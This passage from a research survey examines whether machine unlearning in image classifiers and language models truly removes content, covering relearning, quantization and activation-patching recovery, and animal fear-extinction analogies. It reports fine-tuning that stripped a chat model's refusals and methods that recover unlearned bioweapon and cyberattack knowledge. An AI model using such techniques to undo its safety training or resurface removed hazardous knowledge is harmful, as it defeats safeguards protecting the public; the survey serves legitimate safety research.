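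Nobody knows whether drift or shrinkage is the more common kind of forgetting in brains. Stone and Jupp point out that after drift, relearning a part still brings back the rest, but drift tends to make synapses stronger, which takes energy, while shrinkage saves energy but loses this effect.

Researchers can choose how to remove content from a network. If the theorems carry over, adding random noise to the weights should leave the removed content open to recovery through training on retained content, and shrinking the weights should protect against this. But recovery alone would not prove that the network had once learned the content. Stone bred populations of 1,000 small networks, selecting those that did well on twenty associations after learning only ten of them. After many generations, networks learning those ten for the first time also acquired the other ten, because they had inherited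 suitable weights. This is a further reason to compare an unlearned network with a retrained model.

### Removed images that return after training on the others

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. Their main network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and used 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs as the forget set. After unlearning, they trained the network briefly on the 49,500 retained photographs and tested it on removed ones. In other runs, they added 10 or 100 of the removed photographs to this training and tested the network on the other removed ones.

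The choice of airplanes mattered because the retrained model scored almost 100% on typical ones, as with the ten ordinary cat pictures, and nearly as well on randomly chosen ones. That left nothing to recover, so Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on atypical airplanes, which networks tend to misclassify unless they have trained on them. The retrained model classified slightly under half of these correctly, and more training on the retained photographs barely changed its score.

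Three of the unlearning methods were especially vulnerable to relearning. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs for the forget set away from the original outputs while holding them steady for the retain set. Circuit breakers do much the same to the internal activations. Random relabelling trains the network on wrong labels that change at every step. All three methods reduced accuracy on the atypical airplanes to around 50%, close to that of the retrained model. Further training on only the retained photographs then raised it to nearly 100%.

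The pattern was the same when the forget set was 500 atypical photographs from all ten classes. When the retrained model trained on some of the removed photographs, its accuracy on the others stayed very low, since learning to classify one atypical photograph helps little with classifying another. Many of the unlearned networks still returned to nearly 100%. What they had learned from the retained photographs can't explain this recovery, because the retrained model had learned from the same photographs.

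A common privacy test did not detect the problem. The test uses a network's loss on a photograph to judge whether the network trained on it. It was right 51.6% of the time after SCRUB and 52.2% of the time for the retrained model, compared with 50% for random guessing. TAR, a method designed to make unlearned language models resist further training, added no protection here. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but chance variation is unlikely to explain a gap of about fifty percentage points.

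Retraining brought back the most when it used photographs that the network had learned alongside the removed ones. When Siddiqui and colleagues used new photographs of the same ten classes after SCRUB, less came back. The two-weight example suggests why. The original weights satisfy every item the network learned, so relearning any of those items moves the weights towards a line through their original values. New photographs move the weights towards a line that may only pass near those values.

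### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of an unlearned network that predicted its resistance to relearning, one of which was the Euclidean distance between its weights and the original weights. SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling moved the weights only a little, while the more resistant methods moved them further.

The other is linear mode connectivity. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_U$ the unlearned ones, the test measures the accuracy of the networks with weights

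$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_U$$

as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. When accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. When it collapses in between, there is a barrier. The original network had no barrier between it and the SCRUB network, but it did have one between it and the retrained model, even though both had started from the same random weights.

This led to three new methods. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Distance regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is meant to build a loss barrier between the original network and the new one by raising the loss at the midpoint between them. It built a larger barrier than the other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than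 the other two on CIFAR-10. Distance from the original weights therefore predicted resistance to relearning better than barrier size did.

An older method, based on weight decay, trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. After 100 passes through the data, weight decay had reduced accuracy on the removed photographs to 42%, and training on retained photographs brought it back to 66%. With noise, accuracy rose from 46% to 59%. Noise also worked much faster, reducing accuracy to 44% after one pass, when weight decay had removed nothing. Retained training then brought accuracy back to 61%. However, the noise method was less accurate on new photographs after the retained training, at 89.6% compared with 92.8% for weight decay. In general, the methods most resistant to relearning had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

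The ranking of methods was less stable in other tests. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy on the removed photographs after training on the retained ones was 64% for the retrained model, 93% for SCRUB, 79% for noise and 74% for distance regularisation. SCRUB had only lowered accuracy to 86% before this training, so much of its final score was accuracy it had never removed. On a network with almost twice as many weights, distance regularisation lost its resistance to relearning when Siddiqui and colleagues kept the original settings.

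### Where the theorems and the networks disagree

The noise result agrees with the drift theorem, at least in direction, since training on retained photographs improved accuracy on the removed ones. The shrinkage theorem implies that accuracy should have fallen in the weight-decay case, but it rose by 24 percentage points.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested two cruder methods. One halves every weight, and the other, weight dropout, sets a random fifth of the weights to zero. Both then train on the retain set. Halving is the closest match to the theorem, but they only plotted the recovery after these two methods and gave no numbers. They conclude that methods which act on the weights should resist relearning better than methods like SCRUB, which act on outputs or activations. The theorem also supports shrinking the weights, but for a different reason. In their account, shrinkage and noise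 both help by moving the weights a long way.

The theorem assumes that the targets of the removed items are equally likely to be positive or negative, which may explain part of the conflict. Removed airplanes have the same label as 4,500 retained airplanes, so their targets are far from random. In the table above, relearning item 2 after shrinkage greatly helped item 1 when its target was +1. Shrinkage does harm on average only when the removed and retained items are unrelated.

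SCRUB presents a more serious difficulty. If an unlearning method leaves every retained output of a linear network unchanged, it must have moved the weights at right angles to all the retained inputs. Training on those inputs could never reverse that movement, so no removed behaviour would return. The noise method is similarly puzzling because it already includes training on the retain set. Once a linear network has fully relearned the retained items, a second round of training has no errors left to correct.

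Training on the 49,500 retained photographs, with ten outputs each, can correct at most 495,000 of the 11 million independent directions in which the weights can move. If the weights had drifted at random and the photographs were unrelated, this training would remove less than 5% of the drift. The number of directions therefore doesn't explain a return to nearly 100%, which suggests that SCRUB moved the weights mainly in directions that the retained photographs can be used to correct.

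Deep networks differ from linear ones in ways that could allow this. The direction in which a photograph pushes the weights changes as the weights change, so training on retained photographs can come to move the weights in directions it could not at first. The loss on those photographs also never quite reaches zero, so further training keeps moving the weights. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than squared error, because it depends only on whether the right class has the highest score. If unlearning has pushed hundreds of airplanes just over the decision boundary, a small shift can make the network classify them all correctly again at once. We cannot tell from the linear theory how much each of these contributes.

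It also has no layers. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) examined image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class and scored zero on it. Their internal activations for that class still formed a tight cluster, and the main change was in the last-layer weights that connect the cluster to its label. Such damage takes little retraining to repair. Some recoverable structure is normal even in a model retrained without the removed class. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a simple classifier trained on such a model's activations identified 45.1% of pictures from the removed class, using features the model had learned from other classes. Several unlearned networks scored higher, and the highest score came from unlearning with SCRUB.

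### Language models and image generators

The return of removed knowledge in language models after harmless training is called benign relearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) credit Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) with showing that benign data can recover forgotten knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues chose photographs partly because a language model may have inferred the forgotten knowledge from what it retains, and because its score can depend on how a question is worded.

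Invented facts avoid much of this trouble. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used Llama models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then unlearned some of those authors, along with a model that had never trained on the removed ones. They measured extraction strength, a score between 0 and 1 for how readily a model reproduces the removed answers. In the smaller Llama, which has one billion weights, training on the retained authors alone raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and from 0.11 to 0.41 after unlearning by RMU. The score stayed at 0.06 in the model that had never learned the removed authors. This is the same pattern as in the photographs, with the same kind of control.

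Gradient ascent had also damaged the model's other abilities, lowering a general measure of usefulness to 0.20. Retraining on the retained data raised it to 0.60, and restoring these abilities may also have restored the removed content, much as in free-lunch learning. The RMU result is harder to explain this way, because usefulness was still 0.56 when retraining began, yet more of the removed content returned than after gradient ascent. The effect also varied with the model. In a Llama with three billion weights, the score after NPO rose only from 0.08 to 0.11.

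Training on removed and retained authors together widened the gap. After this training, the RMU version of the smaller model reached 0.74, while the model that had never learned the removed authors reached 0.07. Very little of the return therefore comes from new learning.

The linear theory also helps to reconcile the surviving-trace account of benign relearning with that of *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which attributes the effect to sentence patterns that the new text shares with the removed text. In the two-weight example, training on one item helps another only to the extent that their inputs overlap, whatever the source of the overlap. Shared sentence patterns are one way for training on two texts to change the same weights. They would determine which texts bring a trace back, but the trace would still have to have survived unlearning.

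Polowczyk and colleagues' MemoRa experiments, which restored concepts to image generators from a few pictures, come closer to relearning a part in the keyboard sense. The pictures were examples of the removed concept, so the models learned some of it afresh from them. New learning alone cannot explain why the same procedure brought back much more after ESD than after MACE. How unlearning leaves the weights must also matter, although both methods had left some of the concept in place before the restoration.

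### Predicting which models will relearn

Weight distance is a flawed predictor, because wrecking a network with random noise also moves its weights a long way. Chen and colleagues propose that it matters more which weights move. Each weight multiplies the activation of its input channel, so its gradient contains that activation as a factor. If the activation is zero throughout the retained text, training on that text cannot change the weight. In the two-weight example, the input to $w_b$ is zero in $\mathbf x_1=(1,0)$, so training on item 1 leaves $w_b$ unchanged. A change that unlearning makes to such a weight should survive later training on retained material.

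Their predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap or FRAG, turns this into a score. Let $W_{ij}$ be an original weight, $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ the size of its input activation on the forget and retain sets, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The importance of the weight to each set is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}.$$

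If $D$ contains the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter mostly to the forget set. Calculating it doesn't require retraining the model.

Chen and colleagues compared the score with how much the removed facts returned in 30 unlearned models after training on removed and retained authors together. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance, where −1 would mean that higher scores always went with less recovery. The FRAG result could be partly circular, because some of the models came from a pruning method that Chen and colleagues had designed on the same principle. Without those models, the correlation was still −0.74 for FRAG but weakened to −0.10 for weight distance.

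FRAG is better at separating two broad kinds of unlearning than at ranking methods within one kind. Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, scores far higher than methods that change nearly every weight slightly, which all score close to zero. The argument about silent channels is also weaker for the training used in this test, since text about the removed authors activates the channels again. Selective pruning can also reduce general knowledge. After retained training, a 14-billion-weight model unlearned with the new pruning method scored 42% on questions about cyberattacks, compared with 55% for RMU. However, its general knowledge score had fallen from 79% to 67% before that training and recovered only to 71%.

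Ataee and Triantafillou's predictor, TRIAGE, seems at first to suggest the opposite. It measures how much unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to a text, meaning how strongly the loss on that text responds to small changes in each weight. When they retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with a larger change in sensitivity on the forget set tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

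The eleven models fall into three groups, however. Three unlearning methods had changed almost nothing, so there was no lost knowledge to recover. Five had changed the model's response to the forget set while leaving its response to general text largely intact. These models regained 6 to 30 percentage points of accuracy (27 for RMU). The other three methods had damaged the model everywhere, and those models regained at most about one point. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between methods that unlearned something and methods that did nothing.

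Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the damaged models' poor recovery to general collapse, so that poor recovery is not evidence that the trace has gone. Sensitivity on ordinary text can identify the collapsed models, because it changed by 11% to 15% in the three that collapsed and by about 2% or less in the five that recovered.

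## Suppression that leaves the original learning in place

Animals can also lose a learned response while keeping its trace. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts a mild electric shock freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without the shock, the freezing declines, which psychologists call extinction. The fear can still return in four ways:

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns with the passing of time.
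- In renewal, it returns when the rat hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the rat receives a shock without the tone.
- In rapid reacquisition, it returns unusually fast when the tone and the shock occur together again. This is a form of savings.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) reviews the standard demonstrations that fear can return after extinction. To study spontaneous recovery, Quirk conditioned rats to fear a tone and extinguished the fear in the same place, then tested separate groups after delays of 0 to 14 days. The longer the delay, the more the rats feared the tone, although they had spent the delay in their home cages. To study renewal, Bouton and Bolles in 1979 conditioned rats in one chamber, extinguished the fear in a second and tested the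 rats in the first, where the fear returned. Fear also returns in a third chamber that the rats have never associated with shocks. It often comes back in the same way after exposure therapy, which treats phobias by extinction.

### A rule in which only inhibition decays

The Rescorla–Wagner model describes learning as the correction of a prediction. Let $w_i$ be the strength of the association between the shock and one feature of the situation, such as the tone or the room. Let $f_i$ be 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is not. The animal's expectation of a shock, which sets its level of fear, is

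$$\hat y=\max\Big(\sum_i f_i w_i,\;0\Big).$$

If $y$ is 1 when a shock comes and 0 when none does, Paskewitz and colleagues' revised rule changes each weight by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\lambda f_i\,(y-\hat y)-\rho\,I[w_i<0]\,w_i.$$

The middle term is ordinary learning at the rate $\lambda$. The last term, which is new, makes only negative weights decay towards zero, at the rate $\rho$, because $I[w_i<0]$ is 1 for negative weights and 0 for all others.

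Suppose a rat has learned a weight of 1 for the tone, and extinction takes place in a new room with a weight of 0. Each tone without a shock lowers both weights by the same amount. When the tone reaches +0.5 and the room −0.5, the two cancel, so the rat expects no shock and shows no fear. The room has become a safety signal that hides what remains of the tone's association. Because the prediction is now correct, learning stops with half of the original association still in place.

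Three of the four forms of return follow from these two numbers. In a different room, the safety signal is absent and the response is immediately 0.5. In the same room, if the room's negative weight decays by 10% at each step, it shrinks to −0.17 after ten steps and the response rises to 0.33. If the rat receives one shock in the room without the tone, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the room's weight rises from −0.5 to −0.2 and the tone produces a response of 0.3.

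The rule does not explain rapid reacquisition in the room where extinction took place. One pairing of tone and shock raises both weights by 0.3, so the response goes from 0 to 0.6, as it would in a rat that has never heard the tone. No linear network can show savings under these conditions, because the course of its relearning depends only on its starting output, not on the weights that cancel out to produce it. A test of relearning speed could therefore miss a trace hidden in this way.

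The decay has to be one-sided, because if both weights shrank by 10% at each step, they would keep cancelling each other and the fear would never return. Hendersen found evidence for this asymmetry in rats trained to fear one cue and treat another as a safety signal. The feared cue alone caused as much fear after 35 days as after one day. When both cues appeared together, however, the rats were more afraid after 35 days, so the safety signal had weakened.

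The rule has trouble explaining one kind of spontaneous recovery, in which a rat that undergoes extinction to one cue early and another late afterwards fears the early one more, although the room's safety signal applies equally to both. The rule also predicts that fear will grow less over time when the test takes place outside the extinction room, because no inhibition is present there to decay. Paskewitz and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

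Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, model the basolateral amygdala, a brain region that stores emotional associations, and put the safety memory in different neurons from the fear memory. Harmless tones leave the connections between the tone and the fear neurons unchanged and strengthen connections from the room to a separate group of neurons. The model draws on an experiment in which extinction memories formed among neurons that respond to rewards. Fear returns because the room's connections fade with time while the tone's do not. In this model extinction erases none of the original association, whereas the revised rule erases half of it in the example above.

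### Latent causes

*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an animal explains what it observes by inferring hidden states of the world, or latent causes. During conditioning, it infers a dangerous cause that produces tones and shocks. A sudden run of tones without shocks fits that cause badly, so the animal infers a second, safe cause and learns about that one instead. The original association survives because the animal does not apply the new evidence to it.

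Before trial $i$, the probability that an old cause $c$ is active is proportional to

$$\sum_{j<i}e^{-k(t_i-t_j)}\,\delta(c_j,c)+b.$$

The sum counts the earlier trials that the animal attributed to $c$. $t_j$ is the time of trial $j$, $c_j$ is its cause, and $\delta$ is 1 when $c_j$ matches $c$ and 0 otherwise. Recent trials count for more, at a rate set by $k$, and $b$ is a small constant. Just after extinction, the animal has attributed many recent trials to the safe cause. A month later both sums are close to zero, so only $b$ remains and the two causes are equally likely again, which produces spontaneous recovery. A shock without the tone is evidence that the dangerous cause is active, which produces reinstatement.

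If an abrupt change leads animals to infer a new cause, a gradual change should let them revise the old one. Gershman and colleagues tested this by giving rats three pairings of a tone and a shock, followed a day later by 24 more tones. One group received no shocks during the 24 tones. A second received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third received five shocks that became more frequent. In tests 30 days later, fear returned least in the second group, even though those rats had received five more shocks than the first group.

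The original latent-cause model could not reproduce the difference between the second and third groups. Song and colleagues' version can, but it needs further assumptions, including that rats settle on a single most likely history between sessions. It predicts the order of the groups but not how much each froze. Paskewitz and colleagues explain the same experiment by proposing that occasional early shocks keep the rat attending to the tone, so extinction weakens the tone's association with shock more and makes the room less of a safety signal. The experiment is not enough to tell which account is right.

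Both accounts imply that removing a response quickly can protect its trace. Standard extinction stops changing the tone's weight once the fear has gone, and NPO likewise makes smaller updates as the forget-set text becomes less likely. In animals, extinction works better when it is carried out in several rooms. Under the revised rule, this is because the tone's remaining weight of 0.5 produces fear again in a second room, where further harmless tones reduce it to 0.25. Another approach, retrieval followed by extinction, first reactivates the memory in the hope of making it changeable.

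### Inhibition in language models

A removed behaviour does not return in a frozen network just because time passes, since the weights stay fixed and the same input produces the same probabilities. It can return only if something changes the weights, the activations or the input. Further training could take the place of time if it weakened the inhibition faster than it weakened the original learning.

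Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for inhibition of this kind in Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, after it had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's contribution to an answer as

$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y|x)$ the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer and a negative value that it opposes it. For most of the unlearning methods, opposition to the removed answers grew more than support for them shrank. The neurons that carried the knowledge had largely kept doing so, while others had begun to counteract them.

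This estimate rests on the effect of small changes in activation, so it does not prove that switching off the opposing neurons would restore the answers. Retraining gives some independent support. After training on a tenth of the removed facts, the model correctly answered 68% of the other forgotten questions if it had unlearned by gradient ascent, and 53% if it had unlearned by RMU. Yang and colleagues then took a variant of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set and added a penalty for new opposition, which reduced recovery from 48% to 15%.

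Their evidence for recovery after unrelated training is weaker. After they trained the unlearned models on 1,000 examples of general instructions, Llama's accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from zero to between 14% and 33%. But they had stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of guessing, and the starting score of zero suggests that they tested only questions the model was then getting wrong. A model that guessed again would also score about 33%. In Qwen 2.5, another small open model, accuracy recovered to 64% after unlearning by gradient ascent, which guessing cannot explain. However, this unlearning had also halved accuracy on retained facts, so the recovery may partly come from repairing general damage.

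Methods that misdirect activations show how knowledge could remain intact behind a score at the level of guessing. In *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), one such method trains the model to turn its original activation $h_0$ for forbidden text into

$$h_0+c\,v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction and $c$ sets the size of the push. With a random direction, this lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 54.4% to 25.6% on questions about biological and cyber weapons. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. A model that reached the target exactly would still contain the whole original activation, and subtracting $c\,v$ would recover it. When the researchers chose a direction associated with truthful answers, the model also became more truthful, raising its score on one multiple-choice test from 39.0% to 44.9%. This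 suggests that unlearning had added a signal to the activations, as the target requires.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) tried to get past the misdirection more directly, by copying the original model's activations into unlearned models one layer at a time and testing them on 100 biology questions. This made the removed knowledge available again after RMU and two other methods, so the later layers could evidently still turn the right activations into answers. The copied activations may have supplied the knowledge, as the paper acknowledges, so the result does not prove that the unlearned models had kept it. Deeb and Roger's retraining test avoids this problem, and it too recovered most of the knowledge after RMU.

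*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress the output while the hidden activations keep the information. *An Illusion of Unlearning* supports this for image classifiers. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could again identify the removed classes, although such classifiers also have some success with a model retrained without those classes.

### Forgetting that a little training reverses

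Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning can also hide earlier learning. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in their test. After training on ten examples presenting it as an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none. Further training on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, restored the refusal rate to about 99%.

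This resembles rapid reacquisition more closely than reinstatement, because the ten refusals came with harmful requests much like those in the test. In reinstatement, the outcome alone brings the response back. However, ten examples might be enough to teach such a simple habit from scratch.

Zheng and colleagues addressed this objection in a second experiment. They trained a new network on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and universities, then trained it to answer questions about them. Next they taught it about 20,000 more people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

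To find out whether the facts were gone, they used the same kind of test as Deeb and Roger, retraining copies of the network on questions about half of the original facts and testing those copies on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps, and 96% for those from the end of training on the new people. The network could not have inferred these invented facts, so it must have kept them and lost the ability to produce them when asked.

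The changes to the weights followed a similar pattern. The first 150 steps moved them mostly along the same directions as the earlier training on questions, apparently undoing it. Later steps moved them in very different directions. Keeping the lowest layers fixed while the network learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the first group from 11% to 44%. The network forgot because it learned something new, as in Zhou's experiment, so the result does not show that deliberate unlearning always works this way.

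### Stacked inhibitors

Renewal depends on inhibition tied to a context. Language models may show something similar when trained misbehaviour disappears in one setting and persists in another. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that standard unlearning creates one inhibitor shared by the whole forget set. Retraining on any part of that set would then disable the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

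Their method, Layered Unlearning, is meant to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C, and proceeds in stages:

1. The model unlearns A while training to retain B and C.
2. It unlearns A and B while training to retain C.
3. It unlearns all three.

The first stage has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it should produce an inhibitor specific to A. The second stage should add an inhibitor that covers A and B, and the third should add one that covers A, B and C. Retraining on C would then disable only the last inhibitor, and the other two would still suppress A. Retraining on A would disable all three inhibitors.

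Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with questions about dangerous knowledge, using RMU at each stage. They retrained the model on one part and measured its accuracy on the others, where guessing would score 25%.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, retrained on questions | Layered RMU, retrained on questions | RMU, retrained on raw text | Layered RMU, retrained on raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
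| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The protection worked in only one direction, as the hypothesis predicts. Retraining on C with questions left accuracy on A almost at chance, but retraining on A restored C at least as well as it did after ordinary RMU. Overlap between the parts cannot explain this difference on its own, because the overlap is the same in both directions. A small classifier of 2D points showed the same pattern. Retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after standard unlearning but to only 30% after the layered version, while retraining on A restored accuracy on B to over 90% in both cases.

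The pattern is good evidence for separate inhibitors, although Qian and colleagues inferred the language model's inhibitors from its behaviour and did not locate them. The pattern changed with SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, which gave weaker protection that worked partly in both directions. In a tiny language model trained on sequences of three symbols, protection worked equally well in both directions.

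Layered Unlearning makes suppression harder to reverse without necessarily removing anything. Training on raw text about the dangerous subjects overcame much of the protection, and anyone who has part A can still recover the rest. The comparison with extinction in several rooms is limited, because in the revised Rescorla–Wagner rule each new room further weakens the original association, whereas each new layer here may only add another inhibitor. The method also needs careful tuning at every stage, and the number of pairs of parts the model must tell apart grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.

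### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Removed knowledge can return without any further training. Companies often compress a language model by quantization, which rounds its weights to a small number of allowed values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protected the knowledge the models were supposed to keep, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, which allows 16 values, they retained 83%.

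The results for the books include the right control. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original text. Both unlearning methods had an added term that kept the model's outputs on retained text close to its outputs before unlearning.

| Model | Full precision | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
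| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding does not create knowledge of the books, because it had no such effect on the retrained model. Simple rounding is also a fixed calculation on the unlearned weights, with no access to the original model or the forget set, so whatever it brings back must already have been in those weights. These methods had therefore not achieved removal under Deeb and Roger's definition, which requires the weights to reveal nothing about the removed content.

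The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes each weight. For a block of weights $w$ and $N$ bits, the rounded values are

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. With 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 25, and every weight from −12.5 to 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 1.56, so 3 becomes 3.1 and 5 becomes 4.7, and most of the change survives.

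Unlearning usually makes small changes to the weights because it uses a low learning rate to protect other abilities, often a tenth or less of the rate in ordinary training. A small change alters a weight's rounded value only if the weight was already close to a rounding boundary. If the weights were spread evenly and the rounding step were 25, a change of 2 would move only 8% of them across a boundary. The rounded unlearned model therefore ends up close to the rounded original.

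Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, add a second explanation. They found that unlearning had moved the model into a narrow region of possible weights, where a small change in any of many directions undoes the forgetting. Rounding would then reverse unlearning because it disturbs the weights, even if it did not move them back towards their original values. The two explanations are compatible, but the first accounts more directly for the return of the original knowledge. The second implies that other disturbances of a similar size should also risk reversing unlearning.

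The result gives the slow-store hypothesis some indirect support. The trace survived in the coarse values of the weights, while the suppression depended on finer adjustments. However, rounding separates large changes from small ones, and a weight that barely changed during unlearning may change quickly in other training.

### Unlearning that survives rounding

One defence is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and limited the changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for the forget set. For gradient ascent on the books, this lowered the score after rounding to 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's, but it also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5. With another version of gradient ascent, the unlearned model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before rounding.

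Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, concentrated the changes by freezing the original weights $W_0$ and training two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose scaled product they added to $W_0$ before rounding. This allowed a learning rate at least ten times higher than is usual in unlearning. When they used NPO to unlearn the books, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 for retained knowledge, compared with 50.2 after ordinary unlearning. With gradient ascent, a measure of whether the model still revealed what it had trained on moved closer to a retrained model's score of 0, from −25.7 to −5.9.

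The effect of rounding depends on how the model is deployed. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of the small added matrices alone and found that the method that forgot best at full precision was the most fragile. Models with the additions already merged into the main weights behaved differently. *QUAIL* (2026) trains the model until its outputs on the forget set differ from the original outputs by a set margin, which substantially reduced recovery after 4-bit rounding.

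Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning, but only for the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. They also update only the layers most responsible for forgetting. The table gives their results for the news articles after unlearning with gradient ascent and then rounding to 4 bits.

| Model after 4-bit rounding | Knowledge of removed articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
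|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' defence | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' defence | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Retrained model | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both defences reduce knowledge of the removed articles to about the retrained model's level, and the newer one preserves more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. But a change that survives rounding may not have removed the trace. A strong enough inhibitor would also survive rounding, and further training could still disable it.

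## Fast and slow storage

According to the slow-store hypothesis, the inhibition that hides a removed behaviour is in the parts of a network that change quickly, and the old learning is in the parts that change slowly. This is hard to test in an ordinary network, which has only one number for each connection. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection two numbers, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly.

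### Two weights on each connection

In their network, the slow weight learns gradually and keeps what it has learned. The fast weight changes faster but loses 1% of its value after every update, so it reflects only recent training. The network computes with the sum of the two.

Hinton and Plaut taught the network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns. After 1,300 passes through the set it made almost no errors, so the fast weights had faded to nearly zero and the slow weights held all the knowledge. Next they taught it five new pairs for 400 passes, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they then retrained it on half of the old pairs, the other half at first improved almost as much. Retraining on only ten pairs did nearly the same for the other 90.

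This is free-lunch learning, and Hinton and Plaut point out that it would occur without fast weights. The fast weights only make the recovery temporary. They cancel the damage to the slow weights, which restores the old pairs, and when the fast weights fade, the five new pairs return.

Unlearning would do the opposite if it acted mainly on the fast weights. These would cancel old knowledge that the slow weights still held, and the knowledge would reappear as the fast weights faded. But if unlearning went on for hundreds of passes, as the training on the five new pairs did, it would change the slow weights too, so the outcome depends on how long unlearning lasts.

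### The two-state model

A model of how people learn movements puts numbers on this. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, asked people to reach for a target while holding a robot arm that pushed their hand sideways. With practice, people learn to push back. Let $f(n)$ be the push on trial $n$ and $x(n)$ the amount of it that the person cancels. The error is $e(n)=f(n)-x(n)$, and

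$$x(n)=x_f(n)+x_s(n),$$
$$x_f(n+1)=A_f\,x_f(n)+B_f\,e(n),\qquad x_s(n+1)=A_s\,x_s(n)+B_s\,e(n).$$

$A$ is the fraction that each component retains from one trial to the next, and $B$ is the fraction of the error that it learns from. The values that best fitted people's data were $A_f=0.59$ and $B_f=0.21$ for the fast component, and $A_s=0.992$ and $B_s=0.02$ for the slow one.

The table tracks the model through long training with a push of 1, then four trials with the push reversed, then five trials with no error. Values are given to three decimal places only so that the columns add up; the estimates are much less precise.

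| Stage | Fast component | Slow component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
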